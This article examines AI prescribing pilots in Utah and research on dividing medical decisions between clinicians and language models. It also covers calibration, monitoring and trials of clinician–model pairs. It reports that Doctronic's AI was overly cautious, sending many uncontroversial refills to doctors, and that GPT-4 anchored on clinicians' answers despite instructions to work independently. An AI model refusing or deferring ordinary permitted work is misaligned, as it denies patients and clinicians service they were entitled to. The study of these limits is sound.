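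The office admitted that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic treats long-term illness, where old test results and notes help most. A dispensing record shows that someone collected a drug, but not that their kidneys have begun to fail. Even so, the office recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free video visit. It reasoned that a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help, and that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most.

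The memorandum's other proposals undercut that last reason. The office wanted Doctronic to have current laboratory results on file before renewing three blood thinners on the list, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel. It wanted a recent blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone, which was also on the list. It also wanted flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, removed from the list. By July, Utah had removed several medicines, including one for irregular heartbeats.

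The office also proposed removing a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that denied liability for malpractice. In late August, according to Nonalgorithmic, researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine still described terms that capped damages and denied any physician–patient relationship. They also found no public evidence that the software could access laboratory results or doctors' notes, and wrote that rules cannot escalate based on data the system doesn't have.

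### The results so far

From January to September 2026, Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. The figures come from the company's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, had told Perrone that the system was overly cautious and often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Some patients may also have given up or asked for a drug not on the list. Software that completes about a quarter of requests will save doctors much less time than the proposal suggested.

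Doctronic claims 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Agreement can be high even if the software never catches a problem. If 97 of 100 renewal requests should be approved, a program that approved all 100 would agree with a perfect doctor 97% of the time and miss all three unsafe requests. The share of unsafe requests that the AI stopped would be a more useful figure.

In 13 of the reviewed renewals, two physicians both disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. Thirteen would be about 2% of 600 completed renewals, or 0.6% of all requests, but the true error rate depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed, which was not reported.

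Although no adverse events were reported in 600 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or one patient in 200. This is because when an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The calculation also assumes that Doctronic would learn of every harm, but the agreement requires it to report only the harms it becomes aware of, and a patient who faints two months after a renewal may never tell the company.

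Utah now has 10 volunteer clinicians reviewing the company's figures. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who does not oppose AI prescribing in principle, told Perrone that the state should have demanded such data before the launch.

### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah let an AI start a treatment as well as continue one. Nolla Health's app can prescribe acne creams and other topical treatments to adults, but it does not handle severe acne or prescribe pills. It works from photographs of the face and a set of structured questions, and can choose only from treatments approved in advance. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

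A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will prescribe by itself, and a physician will review its decisions daily. After that, physicians will review a sample each week until the pilot ends in October 2027. This plan stops requiring a physician to approve each prescription after far fewer patients than Doctronic's does.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but this figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's 97%. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state has at least arranged for outside evaluators this time. Two more pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor exercises, had been approved but had not begun by early October.

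### From a renewal to a new diagnosis

In a renewal, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and the patient has already taken the drug. The software has to detect a reason to stop, and it can hand uncertain cases to a doctor, usually with a short delay. Doing this well over many thousands of renewals would be good evidence that Doctronic's AI asks its questions reliably and recognises a worrying answer.

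It would be very little evidence about a patient with a newly weak leg. Someone must first find the signs, then work out where the damage is, and then choose among many causes, some of them rare. Waiting may be unsafe if the cause is pressure on the spinal cord. Acne is a closer comparison because the software makes the first diagnosis, but acne, unlike a lost reflex, is visible in a photograph.

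Doctronic's scientists compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, so in at least 18% the two disagreed about the diagnosis but agreed about the treatment. This can happen when several minor illnesses call for the same treatment, such as rest and a painkiller. Diagnostic errors matter much more in neurology, where a clot and a bleed can cause the same weakness but need opposite treatments.

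Even renewing a neurologic prescription can be harder than it looks. Someone taking donepezil has trouble remembering and may not be able to report fainting or missed doses, so a doctor would ask a relative. Someone taking ropinirole for Parkinson's disease may have a different disease that resembles it early on, and a poor response to the drug is one clue. The chatbot asks whether the drug is working, so it could catch this sooner than a clinic that renews without asking. But a quick renewal could also replace the visit at which a neurologist would have noticed the change in the patient's walk. Comparing the AI's decision with a reviewing physician's would not reveal the mistake if the physician saw only the patient's typed answers.

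## The case for dividing decisions between clinician and model

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argued in an editorial for radiologists that the choice between constant review and full autonomy should be made task by task. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Rajpurkar says that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He and Topol suggest giving AI and radiologists separate jobs. The AI could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, or write the report afterwards. A hospital could also allocate whole cases, so that the AI clears normal scans alone, radiologists take the hard ones, and both work on the rest.

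### Relative accuracy and complementary errors

In 2026 Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu proposed a framework for dividing tasks between clinicians and models. It sorts tasks by how often clinicians are right compared with the model, and by how far their errors are complementary, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

If clinicians are clearly more accurate and the model would correct few of their mistakes, the task is human-dominant and the clinician decides. If the reverse is true, the task is AI-dominant. The other two zones, hybrid review and disagreement resolution, use both. In hybrid review, a clinician reviews the model's answer. Disagreement resolution compares the clinician's answer with the model's and puts the extra effort into cases where they differ.

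Relative accuracy alone would often favour the model. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in JAMA in August 2026 that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make the results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that one co-author runs an AI health company and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI. The JAMA argument is about average results, and the second property can change the answer for a particular task.

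Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients and a neurologist misdiagnoses 20 of the same 100. If the neurologist also misdiagnoses all 10 patients the model gets wrong, the neurologist cannot correct any of the model's errors. If, with the same accuracies, only two patients are misdiagnosed by both, the neurologist is right about the other eight the model gets wrong, and the pair could in principle diagnose 98 correctly. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* explains, the more accurate party gets more cases right, but not necessarily every case the other gets right.

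Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured this overlap with 2,133 written cases, about 40,000 physicians' answers and five models that are now old. Depending on the model, it left the correct diagnosis off its list of five in 34–54% of cases. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases a model missed. Adding one physician's answer improved every model's results, even though most models beat the average physician. This held in neurology too.

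However, a formula combined the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate source, so no physician had to decide whether to believe the model. The models' answers also matched each other more than they matched physicians' answers, especially when the models were wrong, so a second model is likely to be a weaker check than a person of similar accuracy.

### Where some neurologic tasks might fall

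The placements in this table are illustrations, not findings.

| Zone | Neurologic task | Data needed to confirm the placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-dominant | Judging at the bedside whether weakness comes from the spinal cord or a nerve | How often neurologists and the model, working from ordinary notes or video, each match the final diagnosis |
| AI-dominant | Checking a long medication list for interactions with a new anti-seizure drug | Interactions that each misses on the same lists, and how many of the model's misses a reviewer catches |
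| Hybrid review | Choosing a preventive drug for migraine | Errors that clinicians remove and add when they review the model's choice |
| Disagreement resolution | Telling a first seizure from a faint | Separate answers on the same patients, the diagnosis after long follow-up, and how often a second neurologist settles disputes correctly |

Published accuracy figures rarely include all this. *Large Language Models in Neurological Practice* tested older models on 28 patients. Neurologists and ChatGPT each correctly diagnosed 75% of movement disorders and 67% of neuromuscular disorders. They may have missed the same patients or entirely different ones, and each percentage is based on only a handful of people.

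A task can also be too broad to assign to a single zone. In *NeuroVLM-Bench*, Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on single brain images. The models were most reliable on tumours and moderately reliable on stroke, while multiple sclerosis and rare abnormalities remained difficult. "Reading brain scans" might therefore belong in several zones.

### Deciding which cases a clinician sees

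A clinic that divides decisions between clinicians and a model needs a rule for assigning each patient to one or the other. The rule can be based on the model's confidence, disagreement between the model and a clinician, or the patient's condition.

One way to divide decisions is to accept the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and send other cases to a clinician. Developers can first correct the model's stated confidence using cases with known answers. *ConfTriage* (2026) does this for lung nodules, then sends a case to a specialised image classifier if the corrected probability of cancer is too close to 50%. With a margin of 30 percentage points, for example, it would refer a nodule with a 60% probability but not one with a 90% probability. The same rule could send cases to a clinician instead.

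If a model is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, a threshold meant to allow 5% errors will allow 20%. Recalibrating the confidence scores can fix this, but it cannot help if the model is equally confident when right and when wrong, because recalibration doesn't change which cases get the highest scores.

*Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in brain MRI. Eight models looked for a tumour or other gross abnormality in 3,888 single images from healthy volunteers and people treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour. The researchers tried every possible threshold for accepting a model's answer, with the correct answers already known. For the glioma patients, no threshold brought any model's error rate on accepted answers down to 5%. With a 10% limit, the best model, Gemma-4-12B, could keep 24.4% of the images, and the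 others at most 2.5%. Gemma's average confidence was 97% both when it correctly reported an abnormality and when it reported one that wasn't there.

The choice of patients also affected which model looked safe. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% limit on healthy volunteers without referring anyone, because it seldom reported an abnormality. A hospital that tested it only on healthy people would have approved it, even though it missed 58% of the abnormal images from glioma patients. The models tested were fairly small, freely downloadable and given one image at a time. Stronger models given whole scans may do much better, but they would need the same test.

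A model can also decline to answer, but the best current models seldom do. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as vaccine schedules and drug subsidies. GPT-6 Astra declined 0.7% of the scored questions and answered 7.3% incorrectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4%, yet 31% of the answers it did give were wrong. A clinic can send declined questions to a doctor, but it has no such signal when a model gives a wrong answer confidently.

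Models may also answer too soon. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), models and three clinicians read simulated triage conversations in stages and could choose an urgency level or wait for more information. The clinicians tended to wait longer. Their choices agreed almost perfectly with the reference answers, while the best model's agreement was only fair.

Routing by disagreement does not require the model to report its confidence. In the version that Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied, a person and a machine judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if they differ, a second person decides. If each person is right with probability *h* and the machine with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, then:

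Accuracy = *hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*m*

The combined decision is correct when the first clinician and the model are both right, or when only one of them is right and the second clinician agrees with that one. If clinicians are 80% accurate and the model is 85% accurate, combined accuracy is 91.2%, and 29% of cases need a second clinician. If the model is 95% accurate, combined accuracy is 94.4%, slightly worse than the model alone. With clinicians at 80%, the combination outperforms the model alone only when the model's accuracy is below about 94%.

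Real errors overlap more than the formula assumes. Berger and colleagues applied the method to six existing datasets, including two on skin cancer that used image classifiers. The method beat a majority vote of three people on all six and needed 28–44% fewer human judgements, but the machine alone did better than the method on every dataset.

If the clinician and the model make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so nobody reviews the case again. Poor calibration makes this more likely if the clinician sees the model's answer first, since a wrong answer stated very confidently may persuade the clinician. The method works as intended only if the clinician answers independently.

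When a model has good reason to disagree with a clinician, someone still has to make the right decision. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics where a model checked clinicians' notes during visits. According to OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, a red alert marks a safety-critical concern, and the clinician must view it before continuing. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs linked to red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%, and the experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The clinician who had written the notes also decided how to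 respond to the alert. A second clinician might have responded differently, but many clinics do not have one available.

Dividing decisions by condition is simpler. A clinic might let the model manage established migraine and send every suspected case of multiple sclerosis to a neurologist. But someone has to identify the condition first. Bleeding around the brain can begin with a sudden headache, and if the model labels it migraine, the patient won't be referred to a neurologist. Referring patients by symptom, so that anyone with a sudden, severe headache sees a doctor, avoids relying on the model's diagnosis but leads to more referrals.

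Clinics can also combine rules. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that accepts a diagnosis only if confidence is high, the recorded symptoms support it and the language of the note raises no concern. Each added condition may stop errors the others miss, but it leaves fewer cases for the model to handle alone.

### Monitoring across many cases

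A clinician who sees one patient at a time may not notice that a model has become less accurate overall. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI described as 96% accurate. The AI's actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first 10 recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

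The participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%, although the unaided accuracy of those who first answered on their own did not fall. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed. The AI's decline was much steeper than most real faults would cause, which should have made it easier to spot.

Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share responsibility because they can track performance across many patients. If a model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a neurologist who uses it for 20 patients a month will see one extra error a month on average, which could easily be chance. A hospital group that uses it for 2,000 patients will see about 100 extra errors.

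In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose pooling results from different tasks that rely on the same ability. In their example, a model occasionally omits facts from discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. Each task has too few omissions to stand out, but together they show that the model loses information when the input is too long. The hospital can then fix the problem in all three tasks by shortening the input.

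Kellogg and colleagues suggest that automated checks, including other language models, screen the output and that people review what the checks flag. Because models tend to make the same errors, people would also need to review some unflagged cases. Kellogg and colleagues would still monitor the riskiest uses individually, such as treatment recommendations made with no clinician involved.

Many hospitals are not set up for this kind of monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance. Monitoring is harder in neurology because the correct diagnosis may become clear only late. It can take years to learn that a patient treated for Parkinson's disease has something else, so recent performance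 data won't show the error.

### Unknown accuracy, new versions and old habits

Critics can object that a clinic seldom knows how accurate its own clinicians and model are. Results from elsewhere may not apply. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of AI after development, found that strong early results often did not persist in later tests or at other hospitals. A clinic could address this by running the model on its own patients, recording its answers without showing them to clinicians, and comparing them with the clinicians' answers case by case. This would measure which is more accurate and how often each is right when the other is wrong.

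Measuring how often clinicians are right when the model is wrong also takes many patients, because only the model's errors count. A model with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors in 1,000 patients. A headache clinic could collect that many cases, but for a rare neuromuscular disease, hospitals would have to pool theirs before there was a good basis for calling the task AI-dominant.

Another objection is that the measurements go out of date with each new version. On Epstein's questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73% and Claude Opus 5 scored 83%. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 65% and Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57%, though chance could explain the fall. An improved average can also hide new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging search results and found that newer versions in all six model families failed on some items that older ones had got right.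 New errors like these could change which mistakes a clinician can catch.

Hospitals could require vendors to announce updates and rerun a stored set of local cases before accepting each one. They can reuse the clinicians' earlier answers to those cases, so each new comparison takes much less work than the first. But Kellogg and colleagues warn that hospitals may not know when a vendor has changed a model, and Epstein, a general practitioner, says practices are rarely told which model a product uses.

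Clinicians may also come to follow the zones out of habit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists who used an image-reading AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second. The rejection rates alone don't show whether they had learned that the AI was usually right or had stopped checking as carefully.

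*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* recommends choosing in advance two or three events that automatically trigger a review, such as a sustained decline in calibration or worsening results in one group of patients, and making a standing committee responsible for acting on them. AI-dominant tasks would need a further check, because once clinicians stop doing a task there are no human answers to compare with the model's. A hospital could keep sending a random sample of those cases to clinicians who cannot see the model's recommendations.

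## Whether clinicians with a model do better than the model alone

A hospital that runs a model silently on its own patients, and compares the answers with its clinicians' case by case, can work out how good a clinician's review must be to beat the model. The calculation uses the adoption rate (how often clinicians switch when only the model is right) and the retention rate (how often they keep their answer when only they are right):

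Final accuracy = both right + adoption rate × model-only right + retention rate × clinician-only right

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, the clinician alone gets 70 right and the model alone gets 85. The adoption rate is 60% and the retention rate is 65%.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right after the clinician sees the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 62 | 62 |
| Only the model | 23 | 13.8 |
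| Only the clinician | 8 | 5.2 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

The advice takes the clinician from 70 to 81, but the model would have got 85 without any review. At the same retention rate, the clinician would have to adopt more than about 77% of the model's right answers for the pair to win. In general, the pair beats the model only if:

Adoption rate > 1 − retention rate × (clinician-only right ÷ model-only right)

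To beat the model alone, even a clinician who never gave up a right answer would need an adoption rate above 65%. The required rate rises as the model improves. Suppose a new version gets 95 cases right, including 27 that the clinician gets wrong, while the clinician gets 2 right that the model gets wrong. With retention still at 65%, the clinician must now adopt more than 95% of the right answers that only the model gave. A clinician who improved on the old version's results could therefore make the new version's worse with the same adoption and retention rates.

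The formula assumes that if the clinician and the model are both right or both wrong at first, discussion won't change whether the final answer is right. However, a question from the model may lead the clinician to a correct diagnosis that neither had at first, and a long list of alternatives may lead the clinician to abandon a correct answer that both had given.

### Two trials with the same six cases

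In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians, most of them in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4, now several generations old, as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

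For each case the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers out of 19 without knowing who or what had written them. The findings were worth 12 points and the final diagnosis only two.

Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%. After statistical adjustment, it scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using only conventional resources, but the 95% confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points) because the model was run only three times through six cases.

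The physicians gained almost nothing from using a model that outscored them. Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may be the reason, since they had refined the prompt for the model-alone runs while the physicians wrote their own. Physicians may also have seen good answers and rejected them. The marking scheme could have widened the gap in scores, because a model that writes out every relevant finding earns points for doing so even when its diagnosis is the same as the physician's.

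Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested whether a better-designed exchange between clinician and model would help. They used the same six cases and marking scheme with 70 US clinicians, almost all in internal medicine. They gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyse the case independently, compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out disagreements, criticise each diagnosis and invite discussion. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before answering, while others answered first and could revise after seeing it.

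Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. Both gains were statistically significant. The score for the model alone is 90% in the article's abstract and 87% in its results. The median in the discussion is 89.5%, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the average. The 87% is the better figure to compare with the clinicians' scores, which are also averages.

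The model alone scored highest on either figure. Its lead over the assisted clinicians was not significant, but its score came from only 30 answers, so the trial could have missed a real difference. The model's score may also have been too low, because it listed seven next steps without ranking them and the graders marked the first three as its answer.

The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's own first answers. These clinicians reached 82% on their second attempt at each case, and nobody made a second attempt without AI, so some of the seven-point gain may have come from thinking again. The 85% does not have this problem, because the clinicians who started with the model's analysis answered each case only once.

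GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, so a stronger model does not explain why clinicians gained more in the later one. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the way the exchange between clinician and model was designed, but they also note that their participants had more experience with language models than those in the first trial. No trial has randomly assigned clinicians to one design or the other.

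Four of the 19 points covered the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient. In the second-opinion group, the score on these four points rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. The article gives no matching figure for the model alone, so it does not show whether the clinicians added anything to the model on these decisions.

In one transcript, a clinician corrected the model after it described a patient as having a fever, pointing out that the case did not mention one. The model agreed and cited the recorded temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C), which is below the usual threshold for fever. But 14 of the 43 clinicians in the second-opinion group asked the model nothing after reading its analysis, and all 14 still changed their answers. About 96% of participants said the recommendations made them more confident in their diagnoses.

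Other studies have found similar results. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise a 2025 randomised trial on patient management rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. They also cite two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a model beat unassisted clinicians on average, though the size of the difference varied a lot between studies. There is now fair evidence that models help clinicians with written cases, but much less evidence that adding a clinician improves on the model alone.

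### Who should answer first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, total scores did not clearly differ between clinicians who saw the model's analysis before giving their own opinion and those who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored 3 points higher, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which was statistically significant.

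A likely reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Anchoring on the model helps when the model is usually right, as it was on these six cases, but would do harm where the model is wrong. Other experiments plant errors in the advice to test for this.

The model also anchored on the clinicians' answers, although it had been instructed to finish its own analysis before considering them. The researchers compared 29 encounters in which GPT-4 received the clinician's answers along with the case and 29 in which it received only the case. The model's own analysis contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had the clinician's answers and 3% of the time when it did not. For next steps, the overlap was complete 52% of the time with the clinician's answers and 24% without them.

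This was an unplanned analysis of two of the six cases, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the size of the gap is hard to dismiss. If a neurologist wrongly suspects migraine and the model repeats that suspicion when it would otherwise have correctly suggested a bleed, the neurologist has no right answer to adopt and may become more confident in the wrong one.

Developers could reduce the problem by running the model on the case before anyone enters an opinion. In a clinic that may not be enough, because the notes often already contain one, as when a referral letter is headed "suspected multiple sclerosis".

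### Models compared with clinicians, not combined with them

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program that directs a language model through a diagnosis step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the program decides what to ask about the history and examination, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. Microsoft's researchers published their results in Science on 22 October 2026.

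The main test used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes the simulation. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient. A second model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test didn't lead toward the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

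MAI-DxO is one language model playing five roles: one keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one tracks costs and one checks for consistency. In the 2025 version, this setup lowered costs much more than it raised accuracy. OpenAI's o3 model alone reached 78.6% accuracy at an average of $7,850 per case for visits and tests. With MAI-DxO, it reached 79.9% at $2,397. The physicians in that version spent an average of $2,963.

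In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

No physician worked with MAI-DxO in these comparisons, so they cannot show how a pair would do, but they do show how demanding it would be to review the system's answers. Suppose the system's 83% accuracy and the physicians' 36% applied to the same 100 difficult cases. At best, the physicians would solve all 17 cases the system missed, leaving 19 that both solved and 64 that only the system solved. If physicians kept their own right answer 65% of the time when the system was wrong, they would have to adopt at least 83% of the right answers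 that only the system found to improve on its accuracy. If the errors were independent, they would have to adopt about 93%.

Physicians may be better at checking a diagnosis than the study suggests, because recognising a correct diagnosis that someone else has proposed is often easier than thinking of it, particularly if a further test can confirm it. The physicians in the study also worked individually, whereas hospitals usually handle cases this unusual with a team of specialists. A neurologist reviewing a neurologic diagnosis might do much better than a generalist did across all of medicine.

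The Harvard-led study tested o1-preview on teaching cases and, according to M3 Global Research, on the charts of 76 people seen at a Boston emergency department. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model named the correct diagnosis, or one close to it, in 67% of the emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians, a difference of about nine patients. Human Progress, quoting the news story in Science, puts the physicians' accuracy at roughly 50–55% and says the figures come from the early stage of care, when little information is available.

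Real charts are a harder test than edited cases because they contain irrelevant details and gaps. The model tested, o1, is also old. It came out in late 2024, which a researcher quoted in Smithsonian magazine compared to ancient history. Current models would probably do better. But this test again compared physicians with a model. If the physicians had used the model as an adviser, the result would have depended on how often they accepted its answer when their own was wrong.

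### When researchers measured what happened to patients

The Kenyan primary-care trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed patients after the visit. Treatment failed in about 2% of them, whether or not their clinicians had the model. The trial had no model-alone group, so it can help show whether the model helps clinicians but not whether clinicians improve on the model.

Clinicians seldom followed the model's alerts in full, which could explain the result. Perhaps, also, most of these patients would have recovered whatever the clinician did, so better decisions could have had little effect on the outcome.

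Rare failures are also hard to study. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. It would need more if it randomised clinics or clinicians instead of patients. A trial in acute stroke would need far fewer, because death and lasting disability are common enough to compare. For a slow disease such as Parkinson's, researchers might have to follow patients for years before a better early diagnosis made a visible difference to their daily lives.

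### Nerve and muscle tests

Neurology has one direct comparison of a model, physicians, and the two together, and the physicians did far better than the model. It involved reports on nerve conduction studies and electromyography. In these tests, a clinician sends small electric pulses along the nerves, records the muscles' activity with a needle, and writes an interpretation. The results can distinguish a trapped nerve from a muscle disease, for example.

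*Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 studies, reports a quality score of 0.70 for AI alone. Physicians who used the AI and physicians who worked without it both scored 0.94.

The review presents this as support for using AI as a "copilot". Physicians raised the quality of the AI-drafted reports by 0.24, which is good evidence for keeping them involved. But they did just as well without the AI, so the result isn't evidence that it improved their reports. A draft could still be useful if correcting it takes less time than writing a report from scratch, but a quality score doesn't measure time.

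The AI has probably improved since. The review also covers a later system from Gorenshtein's group that divides the work among three AI agents and raised the accuracy of test interpretation from 62.6% to 92.2%. Accuracy and report quality are different measures, so the 92.2% can't be compared with the physicians' 0.94, but the improvement makes the 0.70 a poor guide to what a current system would score.

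Results also depend on the task. In another study in the review, neurologists scored 55% on complex differential diagnosis (working out which of several diseases best explains a patient's problem), while GPT-4 with retrieval scored 86%. A neurologist reviewing that system's answers would be less accurate than the system, roughly like the physicians compared with MAI-DxO, whereas a neurologist reviewing the nerve-test reports was correcting a model much weaker than themselves. Gorenshtein and colleagues rated all 36 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because they used few patients, a single hospital or invented cases. The nerve-test study was one of only six that tested a model on patients prospectively.

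### What written cases leave out

A written case includes findings from an examination that someone has already done. Goh and colleagues replaced telltale medical terms in their cases with ordinary descriptions, so that "livedo reticularis" became a purple, red, lacy rash. This made the diagnosis harder to guess, but the reader still learned what the rash looked like. The equivalent in neurology would be to replace "Babinski sign" with a description of the big toe moving upwards when someone strokes the sole. A clinician who did the test badly, or not at all, would not have that movement to describe.

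MAI-DxO had to ask for such findings, which is closer to clinical practice, but the Gatekeeper's answers were always consistent with the case. A real patient may say the weakness began yesterday although a relative noticed it last month, and two neurologists may disagree about whether a reflex is brisk. A model that asks excellent questions could still go wrong if the answers are unreliable.

Written cases may also suit models because, as Everett and colleagues point out, models train on large amounts of text that includes cases in this format. The researchers who first chose the cases used in the trial left out very simple cases and extremely rare diseases, although headache clinics see many very simple cases and neuromuscular clinics see many extremely rare diseases.

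The trials left out parts of ordinary practice, which made clinicians look worse than they are in some ways and better in others. A neurologist who is unsure can normally call a colleague, repeat the examination or see the patient again in two weeks, but the trials ended each case after one answer. On the other hand, the physicians had around ten minutes per case without a ringing phone or a full waiting room, and they knew that researchers would mark their work.

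Treatment decisions are even harder to grade with a marking scheme. Arya Rao, a biomedical informaticist at Harvard, made a related point about the o1 study when she said, as Smithsonian magazine reported, that clinical reasoning is not the same as moral reasoning. Graders could not write down in advance a right answer to whether someone with epilepsy should accept more drowsiness for fewer seizures, so trials that need a right answer tend to leave such decisions out.

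Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO, according to EconoTimes. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the patients independently. If they publish the results case by case, the study could show how often both, only one, or neither is right. It would measure adoption or retention only if the physicians then saw the system's answer and could change their own.

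## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted an error in a model's advice on a written case. The case described a 55-year-old woman with trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse through the day, and blood antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. The model's suggested diagnosis was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease in which the nerve cells that control movement die. To support this diagnosis, the advice cited an electromyogram, the needle test of muscle activity, which nobody had supplied.

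Trouble swallowing fits either disease, but the other findings point away from ALS. ALS usually spares the muscles that raise the eyelids, and its weakness progresses over months. In myasthenia gravis, the muscles tire with use and recover with rest. The antibodies are rare in people without myasthenia gravis. Even a physician who had forgotten all this could have checked the case for the electromyogram and found none. The mistake would matter a great deal for a real patient, because myasthenia gravis usually responds well to treatment and ALS does not.

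### The Lahore trial

Qazi and colleagues (NEJM AI, 2026) gave 44 physicians 75 minutes for six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers. They could consult their usual references and advice from GPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the physicians, the advice contained a deliberate error in three of the cases, while the other half received error-free advice. Reading the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

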